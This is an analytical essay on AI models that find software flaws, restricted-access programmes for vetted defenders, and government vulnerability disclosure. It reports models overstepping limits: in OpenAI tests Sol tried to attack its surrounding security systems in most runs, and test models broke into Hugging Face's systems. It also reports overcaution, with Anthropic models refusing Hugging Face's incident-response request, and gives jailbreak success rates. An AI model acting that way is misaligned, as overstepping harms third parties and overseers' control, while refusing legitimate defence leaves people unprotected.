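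Anthropic itself searches for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. It publishes running totals from this search. Alan Coopersmith copied the first totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
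|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Most of the drop between the first two rows comes from checking, in which one of six outside security firms reproduces each flaw, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws and confirmed 94.2 percent of those as real. Anthropic calls this human review the "rate limiting step", and some confirmed flaws have not yet been reported. To avoid this delay, the company also sends unchecked reports to maintainers, many of whom have asked for them. In November these made up over three fifths of the reports.

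Maintainers then have to patch the flaws. According to Anthropic's May update, serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to report more slowly. They were already dealing with many poor AI-generated bug reports from other people.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, has been the most persistent critic of these results. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 fixes, using Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for each flaw that the company has reported or plans to report. Patrick Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the figures and explains that the larger one, 629, includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Between early September and 2 November,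 Garrity's count rose by 15, while the larger count rose by 208, measured from the 421 that Garrity quoted from Anthropic's dashboard in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The larger count seems the better measure of repair, because a patch protects people even if the maintainer never replied, but it still covers only an eighth of the flaws reported.

Garrity's doubts about quality are harder to dismiss. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. The 94.2 percent figure also covers only what the outside firms reviewed, and it includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that maintainers see no reason to fix.

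Maintainers have had very different experiences. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, had worked through 34 recent reports by November, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The maintainer of radare2, a program for analysing other programs, received 372 reports in one email. Writing as pancake in *Myths in R2Land* (2026), he said he could reproduce every one and found no false alarms. The difference may be partly because many people had already searched curl thoroughly.

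Accurate reports were also a problem for radare2. One person maintains its million lines of code as a hobby, with a policy of fixing and publishing any known vulnerability within 24 hours. He says Mozilla's 271 fixes took more than a hundred developers about two months.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that the company withholds the details of its findings and asks people to trust it. Publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic has a reason to withhold them. It partly addresses the complaint by publishing a *hash* of each finding, a string of characters computed from the full report. The hash doesn't reveal what the report contains, but once the report is published, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the text, as *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. A match proves what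 the company had recorded, but not whether the flaw was serious.

### The arithmetic of a head start

A head start gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can find them with an equivalent model. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model finds 10,000 flaws on its first day and maintainers then repair 50 a day. Repairing them all takes 200 days. If attackers get an equivalent model after 180 days, 1,000 flaws remain, compared with 4,000 if they get it after 120 days.

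But users are safe only once they have installed the patch. Call the number of flaws *N*, the number repaired each day *r*, and the delay before users install a patch *d* days. On day *t*, the number of flaws that still expose users is

*N* − *r* × (*t* − *d*)

as long as repairs are still going on and at least *d* days have passed. With a delay of 30 days, the 1,000 flaws on day 180 become 10,000 − 50 × 150 = 2,500.

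| Attackers catch up on day | Flaws with no patch | Flaws patched, but not yet installed | Total still exposing users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 5,500 |
| 180 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 200 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 230 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 1,500 flaws in the third column may well be the more dangerous ones, because attackers can use each patch to locate the flaw it fixes. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) mentions a test in which Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. If a patch takes a month to install, attackers have plenty of time to write an exploit.

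In this model, shortening the installation delay by a day protects users as much as lengthening the head start by a day, because either removes 50 flaws. Faster repair can do more. If maintainers fixed 60 flaws a day instead of 50, they would have fixed 1,200 more by day 120, the same gain as 24 extra days of head start. A developer that wants to help defenders might therefore do better to pay for repairs than to delay its release a little longer.

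The calculation simplifies a lot. Sensible maintainers repair the worst flaws first, so the last 1,000 should matter less than the first 1,000. But an attacker needs only one flaw that works on the target computer. Nobody finds all the flaws on the first day, either. If defenders find another thousand in the third month, *N* was larger than they thought and the repairs will take longer, although the danger has not grown because those flaws were there all along.

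### How long defenders really have

Actual repair rates in open-source software look much lower than 50 a day. From 22 May to 2 November, Anthropic's count of patched flaws grew by about three a day, while its count of reported flaws grew by about 21. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to get through the reports still open in November. That forecast is too pessimistic, because many of those reports were only weeks old, some will turn out to need no repair, and Anthropic misses some fixes. Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for business customers, they used it to patch over 2,100 flaws.

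The head start also depends on how soon attackers catch up. In its June post on expanding Glasswing, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. The timing matters most for open-weight models, because their users can remove any safeguards. Just Security's analysts expected Chinese companies, which often publish their models' weights, to catch up within months.

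A single figure for the lag would be misleading, because attackers don't get every skill at once. If AISLE is right about small open models, attackers could already use them to recognise some of the flaws, but would be further behind in writing exploits. Anthropic also soon had a competitor. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on the market by early June, and it got through AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as the first version of Mythos Preview. Like Anthropic, OpenAI gives only approved users unrestricted access to its strongest hacking abilities.

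Meanwhile the best models keep improving. AISI measures this by how long an expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that time was 16 minutes. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI did not know whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The estimate rests on few long tasks, and the newest models completed nearly all of them, so it is weak evidence of how much further they could go.

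If the length of tasks that the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, they can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long by the end of a six-month head start. Defenders who always get the newest model can therefore stay ahead of attackers who have just matched the old one. But this helps defenders only with finding flaws and writing patches. It doesn't give a volunteer with 372 reports in his inbox more time to deal with them, and an attacker doesn't need the newest model to exploit a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

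Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner after publication. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that, among flaws attackers are known to have exploited, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. For almost a quarter of these flaws, exploitation began on or before the day of publication, so anyone who waited for the public notice had no head start.

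Defenders don't seem to be keeping up. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Moody's, the credit-rating company, had found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. That is slightly longer than VulnCheck's figure of 80 days, though the two companies may have measured from different starting points. Tenable, which sells tools for finding unpatched systems, concluded from Verizon's annual study of data breaches that organisations are taking longer to deal with flaws that attackers already use. They also have more flaws to deal with. Rapid7, another security company, counted 8,539 new flaws of high or critical severity in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year before.

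So far this has not led to the disaster some people predicted. By November, VulnCheck had attributed the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. The number of flaws attackers exploited within a month of publication also held steady in the first half of the year. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that for now these models were more likely to help defenders than attackers (*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*).

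He treats the two exploited flaws as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but they may equally be a sign that reporting the flaws privately and patching them first worked. It is also early to judge. Attackers have historically exploited 5 or 6 percent of known flaws, but they have had years to get to most of those and only months for these.

### Flaws that better models can't repair

In *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (2026), security researcher Joshua Saxe argues against expecting models to clear the backlog soon by writing, testing and installing patches themselves. He grants that very capable AI could easily deal with some kinds of flaw. For example, writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it is a mistake in any program, so a model can find and fix it with little human help.

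Other flaws depend on what people want. Saxe imagines a hospital database that only doctors who are US citizens may read, and a program that also lets in nurse practitioners who are US citizens. If nobody wrote the rule down, the program contains no evidence of a mistake. For the clinic software, a model would easily infer that patients shouldn't read strangers' records, but not whether a mother may read her teenage son's. Somebody at the clinic has to decide that, and different clinics may decide differently. The problem is worse in large systems, because they span several organisations that don't show each other their code.

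Defenders also can't know when they have finished. Saxe cites another researcher, Halvar Flake, who compared searching for flaws to fishing in a murky lake. If the fish stop biting, the lake may be empty, or you may need a net. This complicates the arithmetic above, where the work ends on day 200, because real maintainers never learn the value of *N*. A better model may find thousands of flaws in code that the last one had passed.

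Some people hope for *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. Saxe objects that a proof holds only under its assumptions. Engineers might prove that a program can't leak secrets as long as it receives safe data, and then have it download data from websites they trust. If a criminal takes over one of those websites, the secrets leak even though the proof is still correct.

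His last argument is that many serious attacks don't use a software flaw, so patching every flaw would not stop them. He imagines a self-spreading program that talks people into giving up their passwords and card details, uses these to rent more computers, and copies itself onto them.

He still thinks repair is worthwhile. He expects defenders to be able to make attacks expensive, especially on code that many other programs rely on, by spending where each dollar prevents the most harm. That seems a more realistic aim for a head start than fixing every vulnerability. A developer could also measure progress toward it, for example by testing whether the most widely used programs have become harder for its own newest model to break into.

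### Why a head start is worth less in biology

In software, defenders need the same skill that makes Mythos Preview dangerous, and many Glasswing partners use the model to write their patches. Defenders who get such a model early can therefore use the head start directly to protect software, even if much of that time is lost to tired volunteers and slow updates.

Understanding a biological threat is only the first step towards protecting people from it. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Trials and manufacturing took until December, when US regulators authorised it, and much of the world waited longer. After a 180-day head start, defenders would have had a promising vaccine but would have protected almost nobody.

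AI can speed up the first step. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 made parts of its own scientists' drug design work about ten times faster. But cutting a vaccine's design time from days to hours doesn't get it to patients much sooner. A model might also help plan trials or run factories, which would save more time, but immune systems will still take just as long to respond to a dose.

Defenders in biology also have trouble knowing what to prepare for. A software company can search its own code and list the weak points, but nobody can examine the human body and list every pathogen that might harm it. An attacker needs to choose only one pathogen, and a vaccine against one virus may do nothing against another.

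Anthropic's release partly reflects the difference. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, so the company had Fable 5 pass most biology and chemistry questions, including many harmless ones, to the weaker model. It planned to lift those blocks for a small number of researchers, mainly so they could develop treatments. There was no biological counterpart to Glasswing's campaign of repairs, and it's not obvious what such a campaign would have repaired.

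Some protections, such as better ventilation in public buildings and stocks of good masks, work against many pathogens. A government with early warning could start on these without knowing which disease to expect. But improving ventilation in a country's schools and hospitals takes years, and Anthropic expected a lead over its rivals of 6 to 12 months.

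## Restricting powerful models to vetted users

Staged release normally ends with everyone having the tool. Under *restricted access*, the owner expects some people never to get it, or never to get its most dangerous functions. Someone has to decide who qualifies and notice if approved users later start abusing the tool.

### Vetted buyers and early warnings

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report how they did it, which requires tools that work like an intruder's. One of the best known is Cobalt Strike, which lets testers control computers they have broken into. Its owner, Fortra, vets buyers before selling them a licence, but customers run the program on their own machines, so a leaked copy keeps working. Criminals removed the licence check from leaked copies, and ransomware gangs came to rely on them. In 2023, Fortra and Microsoft got a US court order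 allowing them to take down servers running these copies. Two years later, Fortra reported that the number it could find had fallen by 80 percent. Stricter vetting of new buyers could not have achieved this, because the copies had already leaked.

Software makers restrict information in a similar way. Since 2008 Microsoft has told selected makers of security products about flaws shortly before it releases the patches, so that their products can recognise attacks as soon as the flaws become public. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for a leak. In 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing software, so close to the patch date that the company investigated whether a member had told them about the flaws. It then stopped sending sample exploit code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including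 China. Checking members' identities would not have helped, because even an honest member has to obey such a law.

AI developers can keep their models on their own computers, which Fortra didn't do with its tool. Toby Shevlane called this *structured access* in a 2022 paper of that name. The developer lets people use the model, usually over the internet, without giving them a copy. It can limit what they do with the model and prevent them from altering it or taking it apart to get around the limits. It can also record how they use the model and revoke their access.

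### How OpenAI vets applicants

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the programme began with automated identity checks, and in April OpenAI added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders. At the same time it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model trained to refuse less security work. One use was analysing compiled software, the form in which most programs reach customers, without the source code. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* describes the model's first users as a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in June, as The Hacker News (2026) notes, and Trusted Access became part of a larger programme called Daybreak.

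In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for people who need to write exploits or attack systems with the owner's permission.

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself, whereas any adult can apply to Daybreak as an individual. OpenAI decides whether to approve applicants based on their identity, the intended use, the risk, and how much they could strengthen the wider cybersecurity field. The last criterion probably favours a well-known researcher over someone who looks after one clinic's computers, though the clinic may need the help more.

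OpenAI checks the identity of approved individuals and requires them to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in. Organisations must route all logins through one company-wide system before they can use Red. The newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval and by default accepts automated requests only from network addresses the customer has registered, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

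Organisations also sign a contract. OpenAI's terms allow only authorised, defensive work by the customer's own staff. The customer must keep the information in its application up to date and report suspected misuse immediately. If someone uses its credentials in breach of the terms, the customer is liable for harm to third parties, without the usual cap. OpenAI may suspend or end access whenever it thinks this is necessary, and owes no refund. Government agencies have a separate tier, which excludes offensive operations.

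These checks are better at establishing users' identities than their intentions. A hired tester and an attacker may type the same request. The difference is whether the target's owner agreed to it, and the model usually doesn't have that information. OpenAI says in the application form that it doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

OpenAI therefore also monitors what approved users do. This is hardest with customers who have Zero Data Retention, a setting under which OpenAI doesn't keep their requests. A security firm has good reason to want this setting, since its requests may describe security flaws in its clients' networks, but OpenAI would most need to look at those same requests after an attack. VPN Central reported that GPT-5.4-Cyber might come with extra limits for such customers, and GPT-6 Cyber generally has an additional requirement for them.

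### What each tier refuses

Blue access removes the classifiers that filter out requests about hacking, but doesn't change the model's own training to refuse. Red access provides models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

In August OpenAI measured the difference by using requests for advanced work, such as combining exploits, bypassing a login check or gaining greater control over a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol was its best general model at the time.

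| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access made almost no difference, but this test is a poor guide to its value because it consisted of the kind of work that Red exists for, and Sol refused nearly all of it even without the filters. The figures don't show how much ordinary defensive work Blue unblocks, which would be more useful to know because OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been complaining of high refusal rates from all the leading models. The test also counts only whether a model responds, so the 95 percent figure doesn't measure how many answers worked.

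One of OpenAI's examples was a request for a complete program to get past a Mac's password store and decrypt the browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. A tester might want this to show a client what a thief could take, but a thief could use it to steal that data. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request. Sol refused with or without filters, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber, although OpenAI had built it for vetted security researchers.

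The models differed less in skill than in what they refused to do. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits in one test, and at finding serious new flaws and judging their severity. Sol did better in a harder exploit-writing test and in one that gave marks for a good written report. Red users were mostly getting help that Sol would refuse, with some extra skill at certain tasks. Restricting GPT-5.6-Cyber therefore protected people only as long as Sol, which anyone could use, kept refusing to help criminals.

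### A Critical model on general release

The public's version mattered even more with OpenAI's next model, Astra. In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it confirmed that the model had. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. It also found a way to take full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, gave Astra 226 challenges based on real systems. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

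OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later as GPT-6 Astra. The company limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, with Blue customers to get access later. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI would not name the companies.

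Unvetted users get a version of Astra with the same underlying ability, so its safeguards have to work. In OpenAI's tests with hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. That is a large improvement, but the remaining 8.5 percent is a lot for a Critical model, and an attacker who fails can try again. Part of OpenAI's response is a more restricted tier for accounts it judges to be higher risk, in which the model refuses a wider range of requests that could serve either attack or defence.

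Stricter safeguards also hinder defenders. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help in responding, but they refused, so it used an open-weight Chinese model instead. A vetting programme helps in such cases only if the victim joined before the attack, because nobody wants to fill in an application while responding to one.

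On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth model for security work that year. OpenAI says it outperforms Astra on most hacking tasks. Researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that a similar study in July with Sol produced less than a fifth as many exploits. The model went first to selected Red customers, and OpenAI planned to offer it to all of them within weeks.

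Google has a similar programme, called Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the safeguards against hacking.

Vetting users doesn't prevent a model from overstepping its user's instructions. OpenAI gave models a very hard exploit task and tested whether they would attack the security systems around them instead. With its safeguards off, Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. An honest customer using a model that oversteps could still end up attacking a third party. OpenAI advises customers to run the models in isolated environments and to turn on a check that reviews risky actions before the model takes them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* reports that the company also trained that model to stay within the limits researchers set.

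### How restricted models leak

In April 2026, unapproved users got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through one of the company's outside vendors. Vetting customers did not prevent this, because the weak point was a supplier. Each approved organisation also has suppliers, contractors and former staff who may still have open accounts. A developer that hosts its model can close a stolen account once it finds out, which is an advantage over Fortra's position with Cobalt Strike. But an intruder may need only an afternoon to find a flaw worth exploiting, and will still know about it after losing access to the model.

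Approved companies may also pass on access deliberately. OpenAI's ordinary terms forbid customers to share or sell these abilities without written consent. Its partner programme gives that consent to some security companies, such as Cloudflare and Cisco, and since August they have been able to build the restricted models into services for their own clients, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. This could help small organisations that would never apply for access themselves. It also means the partner knows the final user better than OpenAI does.

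Stolen model weights are much harder to deal with than a stolen login, because the thief can do anything with them that he could do with an open-weight model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, lists 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribing staff to breaking in over the network. Vetting customers does not prevent most of these thefts, since customers never hold the weights. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model and isolated its systems more strictly.

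Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model itself. In *distillation*, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI published a post in September about disrupting a coordinated campaign against its own models. If a public model refuses to answer questions about hacking, a copier can collect less on the subject. That probably isn't enough, because a model that learns to program well from the other answers will also get better at finding mistakes in programs.

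When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it told users when a weaker model was answering a question about hacking or biology, but not when it had switched models to defend against suspected distillation. AI researchers objected to the secrecy, and Anthropic apologised and made these switches visible two days after the launch, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Hiding the switch makes it harder for a copier to know which answers are worth keeping, but it also misleads honest users about which model they are testing.

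Even if a restricted model never leaks, the restriction will lose its value once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. By that estimate, counting from April, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. On this view, OpenAI's practice of restricting each new model in turn makes some sense, because each restriction only needs to last until the next model arrives.

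### Who should decide

Four authors at Comcast, an American cable and internet company, argue in a paper for Aspen Digital that developers shouldn't decide alone who gets early access. They want public rules for what they call "Responsible Advanced Access", modeled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure because they think its predictable rules made repairs faster.

They see three dangers in letting developers decide for themselves who gets access. No developer knows all the software that telephone networks, power stations and banks depend on, so developers will overlook some companies that need access. Companies left out will suspect favouritism and may lose customers to a competitor that got access. And if developers grant access faster than defenders can absorb it, the rush will cause delays.

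Their rules would settle five questions: who is eligible, what participants owe in return, in what order they get access, who coordinates, and who sets the terms and penalties. Eligibility would depend on how much harm an organisation's failure could cause, or on whether its technology makes it likely to find something useful. They don't ask for a new licensing regime, and think existing American advisory bodies could coordinate. Comcast runs a large network that would probably qualify, so its staff have an interest in how eligibility is decided, but the questions are still good ones.

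The comparison with disclosure has a weakness. Software makers accepted common rules partly because researchers could always publish vulnerabilities anyway. An organisation that a developer refuses access has no similar threat to make. It can go to a rival developer or complain to a government, and without such pressure the rules on access would probably stay voluntary.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, April 2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected to Anthropic's control over Mythos Preview. They thought the company was trying to act responsibly, and that it was sensible to let the makers of the most widely used software patch first. But they didn't think a private company should decide alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, with no say for the people who would suffer from its mistakes.

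They also argued that models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and Linux, and are likely to do worse on medical devices, factory controls and the software of small banks. An attacker who knows one of those fields well could supply the expertise the model lacks, but about fifty large companies can't do the same for defence. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted access for academics and specialists, along with independent audits and published figures on the model's overall performance. One reader of the essay asked how much the risk of abuse would grow once professors shared the model with their graduate students.

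The Stimson Center, an American think tank, goes further and argues in an essay that restriction is mostly the wrong priority, because it concentrates power in a few companies and US agencies while open models catch up anyway. It thinks money and attention would do more good if spent on patching, but the US government was proposing to cut its cyber defence agency's budget by $700 million. The Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview. Its argument is less convincing when it treats restriction and repair as competing priorities, because Glasswing's partners used the months of restriction to look for flaws and fix them. But its criticism does apply to a company that restricts a model without a plan for using the time.

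Allied governments have also objected to being left out. All eleven of Glasswing's named launch partners are headquartered in the United States. Other countries benefit when Microsoft or Apple patches a product, but those patches don't fix software that only their own hospitals or tax offices use. Users can also lose access, as they did in June when a US order made Anthropic withdraw its models. The Stimson Center thinks such risks may push countries towards Chinese models.

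Developers have since widened access somewhat. Anthropic added organisations in more than 15 countries in June. In September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion worth of subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Later that month OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government for defending civilian infrastructure. These measures help with unequal access, but the companies still choose who benefits. OpenAI also earns money from the customers it approves, and regards security as an important source of sales.

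Developers respond to calls for wider access by arguing that every additional user is another possible leak. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said that Astra's abilities would help defenders, but without safeguards "they could also make attackers more effective" (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). OpenAI accepts that its limits will stop some legitimate work.

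A simple calculation shows why the number of users matters. If each of *n* organisations has a chance *p* of leaking access in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1 percent, the chance of at least one leak is 39 percent for 50 organisations and 87 percent for 200. Glasswing grew by roughly that much between April and June. If better vetting and account security halve *p*, the chance for 200 organisations falls to 63 percent. Nobody knows the real value of *p*, and small newcomers may be worse at security than Microsoft. Some leaks also do much more harm than others, and a developer can end some of them within hours.

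This is a good argument for keeping the group small, or for giving most defenders something like Blue rather than Red. It doesn't answer the main complaint in the Comcast paper, which is about who writes the rules. OpenAI could publish its approval standards and let an outside body hear appeals without adding any users. It has a better reason for not naming the testers, since attackers could use a list of everyone with an unrestricted Astra to choose whose accounts to steal.

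## Government decisions on disclosure, export and release

People who object to companies choosing who gets a dangerous model often want a government to choose instead. Governments have made similar choices about computer security for decades. They have kept some flaws secret and reported others, blocked exports of software, and asked researchers not to publish. Protecting the public was seldom their only aim, because many governments also break into other countries' computers.

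### Flaws that a government finds

A software company that finds a vulnerability in its own product has a strong reason to fix it, but the US National Security Agency (NSA) has mixed motives. It protects the government's classified systems and also breaks into foreign ones, and a zero-day in a common program is useful for breaking in only until somebody fixes it.

The US government uses the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw. Agencies make the decision together, and "equities" refers to the interests each agency has at stake. The process dates from about 2010, and the White House published the current rules in November 2017.

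An agency that finds or buys a flaw unknown to the public reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat tells the other members within one working day, and they have five more working days to say whether they agree with the agency's recommendation. If they can't settle a disagreement, the Equities Review Board votes. Its ten members are the departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, plus the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department. If the board votes to disclose the flaw, the agency should tell the product's maker within seven working days if possible. If it votes to keep the flaw secret, it reviews that decision a year later.

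The rules require members to consider how many people use the product, how bad an attack would be, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. Members must weigh these against the flaw's value for spying, police work or military operations, and consider whether the agency could get the same information another way. They also consider the harm to American companies and foreign relations if the government's knowledge of the flaw became public. The missing check in the clinics' booking software would be an easy case, because foreign generals don't use that software. A flaw in a phone used by both foreign generals and American nurses would be much harder, because keeping it secret would help the government spy on the generals but leave the nurses open to attack.

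The public sees little of the results. According to an official report, the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including ten from earlier years that members had reconsidered, but the number it keeps is secret. The rules also exempt some flaws that an agency gets under an agreement with a foreign partner or a private seller.

### What EternalBlue showed

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the file-sharing part of Windows. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The agency warned Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later.

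On 12 May somebody used the exploit to launch WannaCry, a program that locked people's files, demanded a ransom and spread by itself. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. In June Russian military hackers used the same exploit in the NotPetya attack. The White House later estimated that NotPetya had done $10 billion of damage.

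The patch was 59 days old when WannaCry struck, so the NSA's warning gave users a chance to protect themselves. But many organisations take months to install patches, and a warning five years earlier would have protected far more of them. The case also drew attention to the risk that someone steals an exploit, which is separate from the risk that someone else discovers the flaw. Even a well-hidden flaw can be exposed if the agency guards its tools poorly, and an agency arguing to keep a flaw is a poor judge of how well it guards them.

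Better AI models weaken the argument for governments keeping software flaws secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7 percent of such flaws each year. At that rate, about 75 percent of a government's secret flaws would still be unknown to others after five years. If AI models raised the rate to 30 percent, which is only a guess, the share would fall to 17 percent. An agency would get less use out of each flaw, and its own citizens would more often face an attacker who had found the same one.

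In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (May 2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that Microsoft and other companies might use Mythos to find flaws that the US government knew about but had chosen not to tell them. He would gladly accept the resulting loss to American spying in exchange for safer software. He added that rival governments may already have been exploiting some of the flaws Mythos finds.

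Ball also warned that giving governments control of models like Mythos could make software less safe, because governments are the only wholly legitimate organisations with a reason to want other people's software to stay insecure. He still wants government to have a role, with clear public limits. But this conflict of interest is a good reason not to let an agency that collects exploits decide alone who may use a model that finds them.

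### Telling the government about a dangerous capability

The equities process starts with a vulnerability that the government already knows about. With AI, a company is usually the first to learn what its model can do, and the agencies that would have to respond to an attack may find out much later.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a way to shorten that delay. Dual-use capabilities are those that people can use for protection or harm. The proposal loosely follows coordinated vulnerability disclosure, with a coordinator between those who find a capability and those who can defend against it.

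Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can break into the control systems of water plants. Under the proposal, the developer is the *finder*, a role an independent researcher could also fill. The developer reports the evidence to a *coordinator*, which Congress would set up inside the US government. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the important ones to *defenders*, who include working groups of government agencies, each led by one agency.

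The defenders then have to act on the report. In this case they could check how many plants are at risk and arrange for the developer to use the model to find the flaws, so that operators can fix them before anyone announces the capability. The developer could strengthen its safeguards. Companies that rent out computing power could tighten their security and record who their users are. The institute wants developers to prepare plans and contacts in advance, because there is little time to work out whom to call before a model is released.

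The institute's worked example about hacking is similar. Its second example concerns an improvement to a free biological design tool that makes it noticeably better at helping someone design a pathogen. In that case, the government follows progress and develops countermeasures gradually. An early report is still useful, but the tool is already public and the agencies have nothing to patch.

Several experts told the institute that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A company unsure what to report may report nothing, or it may overwhelm the coordinator by reporting everything to avoid liability. The institute noted that the American hotline for child abuse material had recently had trouble with its reports. It also found that no agency was clearly responsible for some AI-specific risks, such as models that act autonomously or deceive people, so a coordinator who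 received a report about one of these would have had no obvious place to send it.

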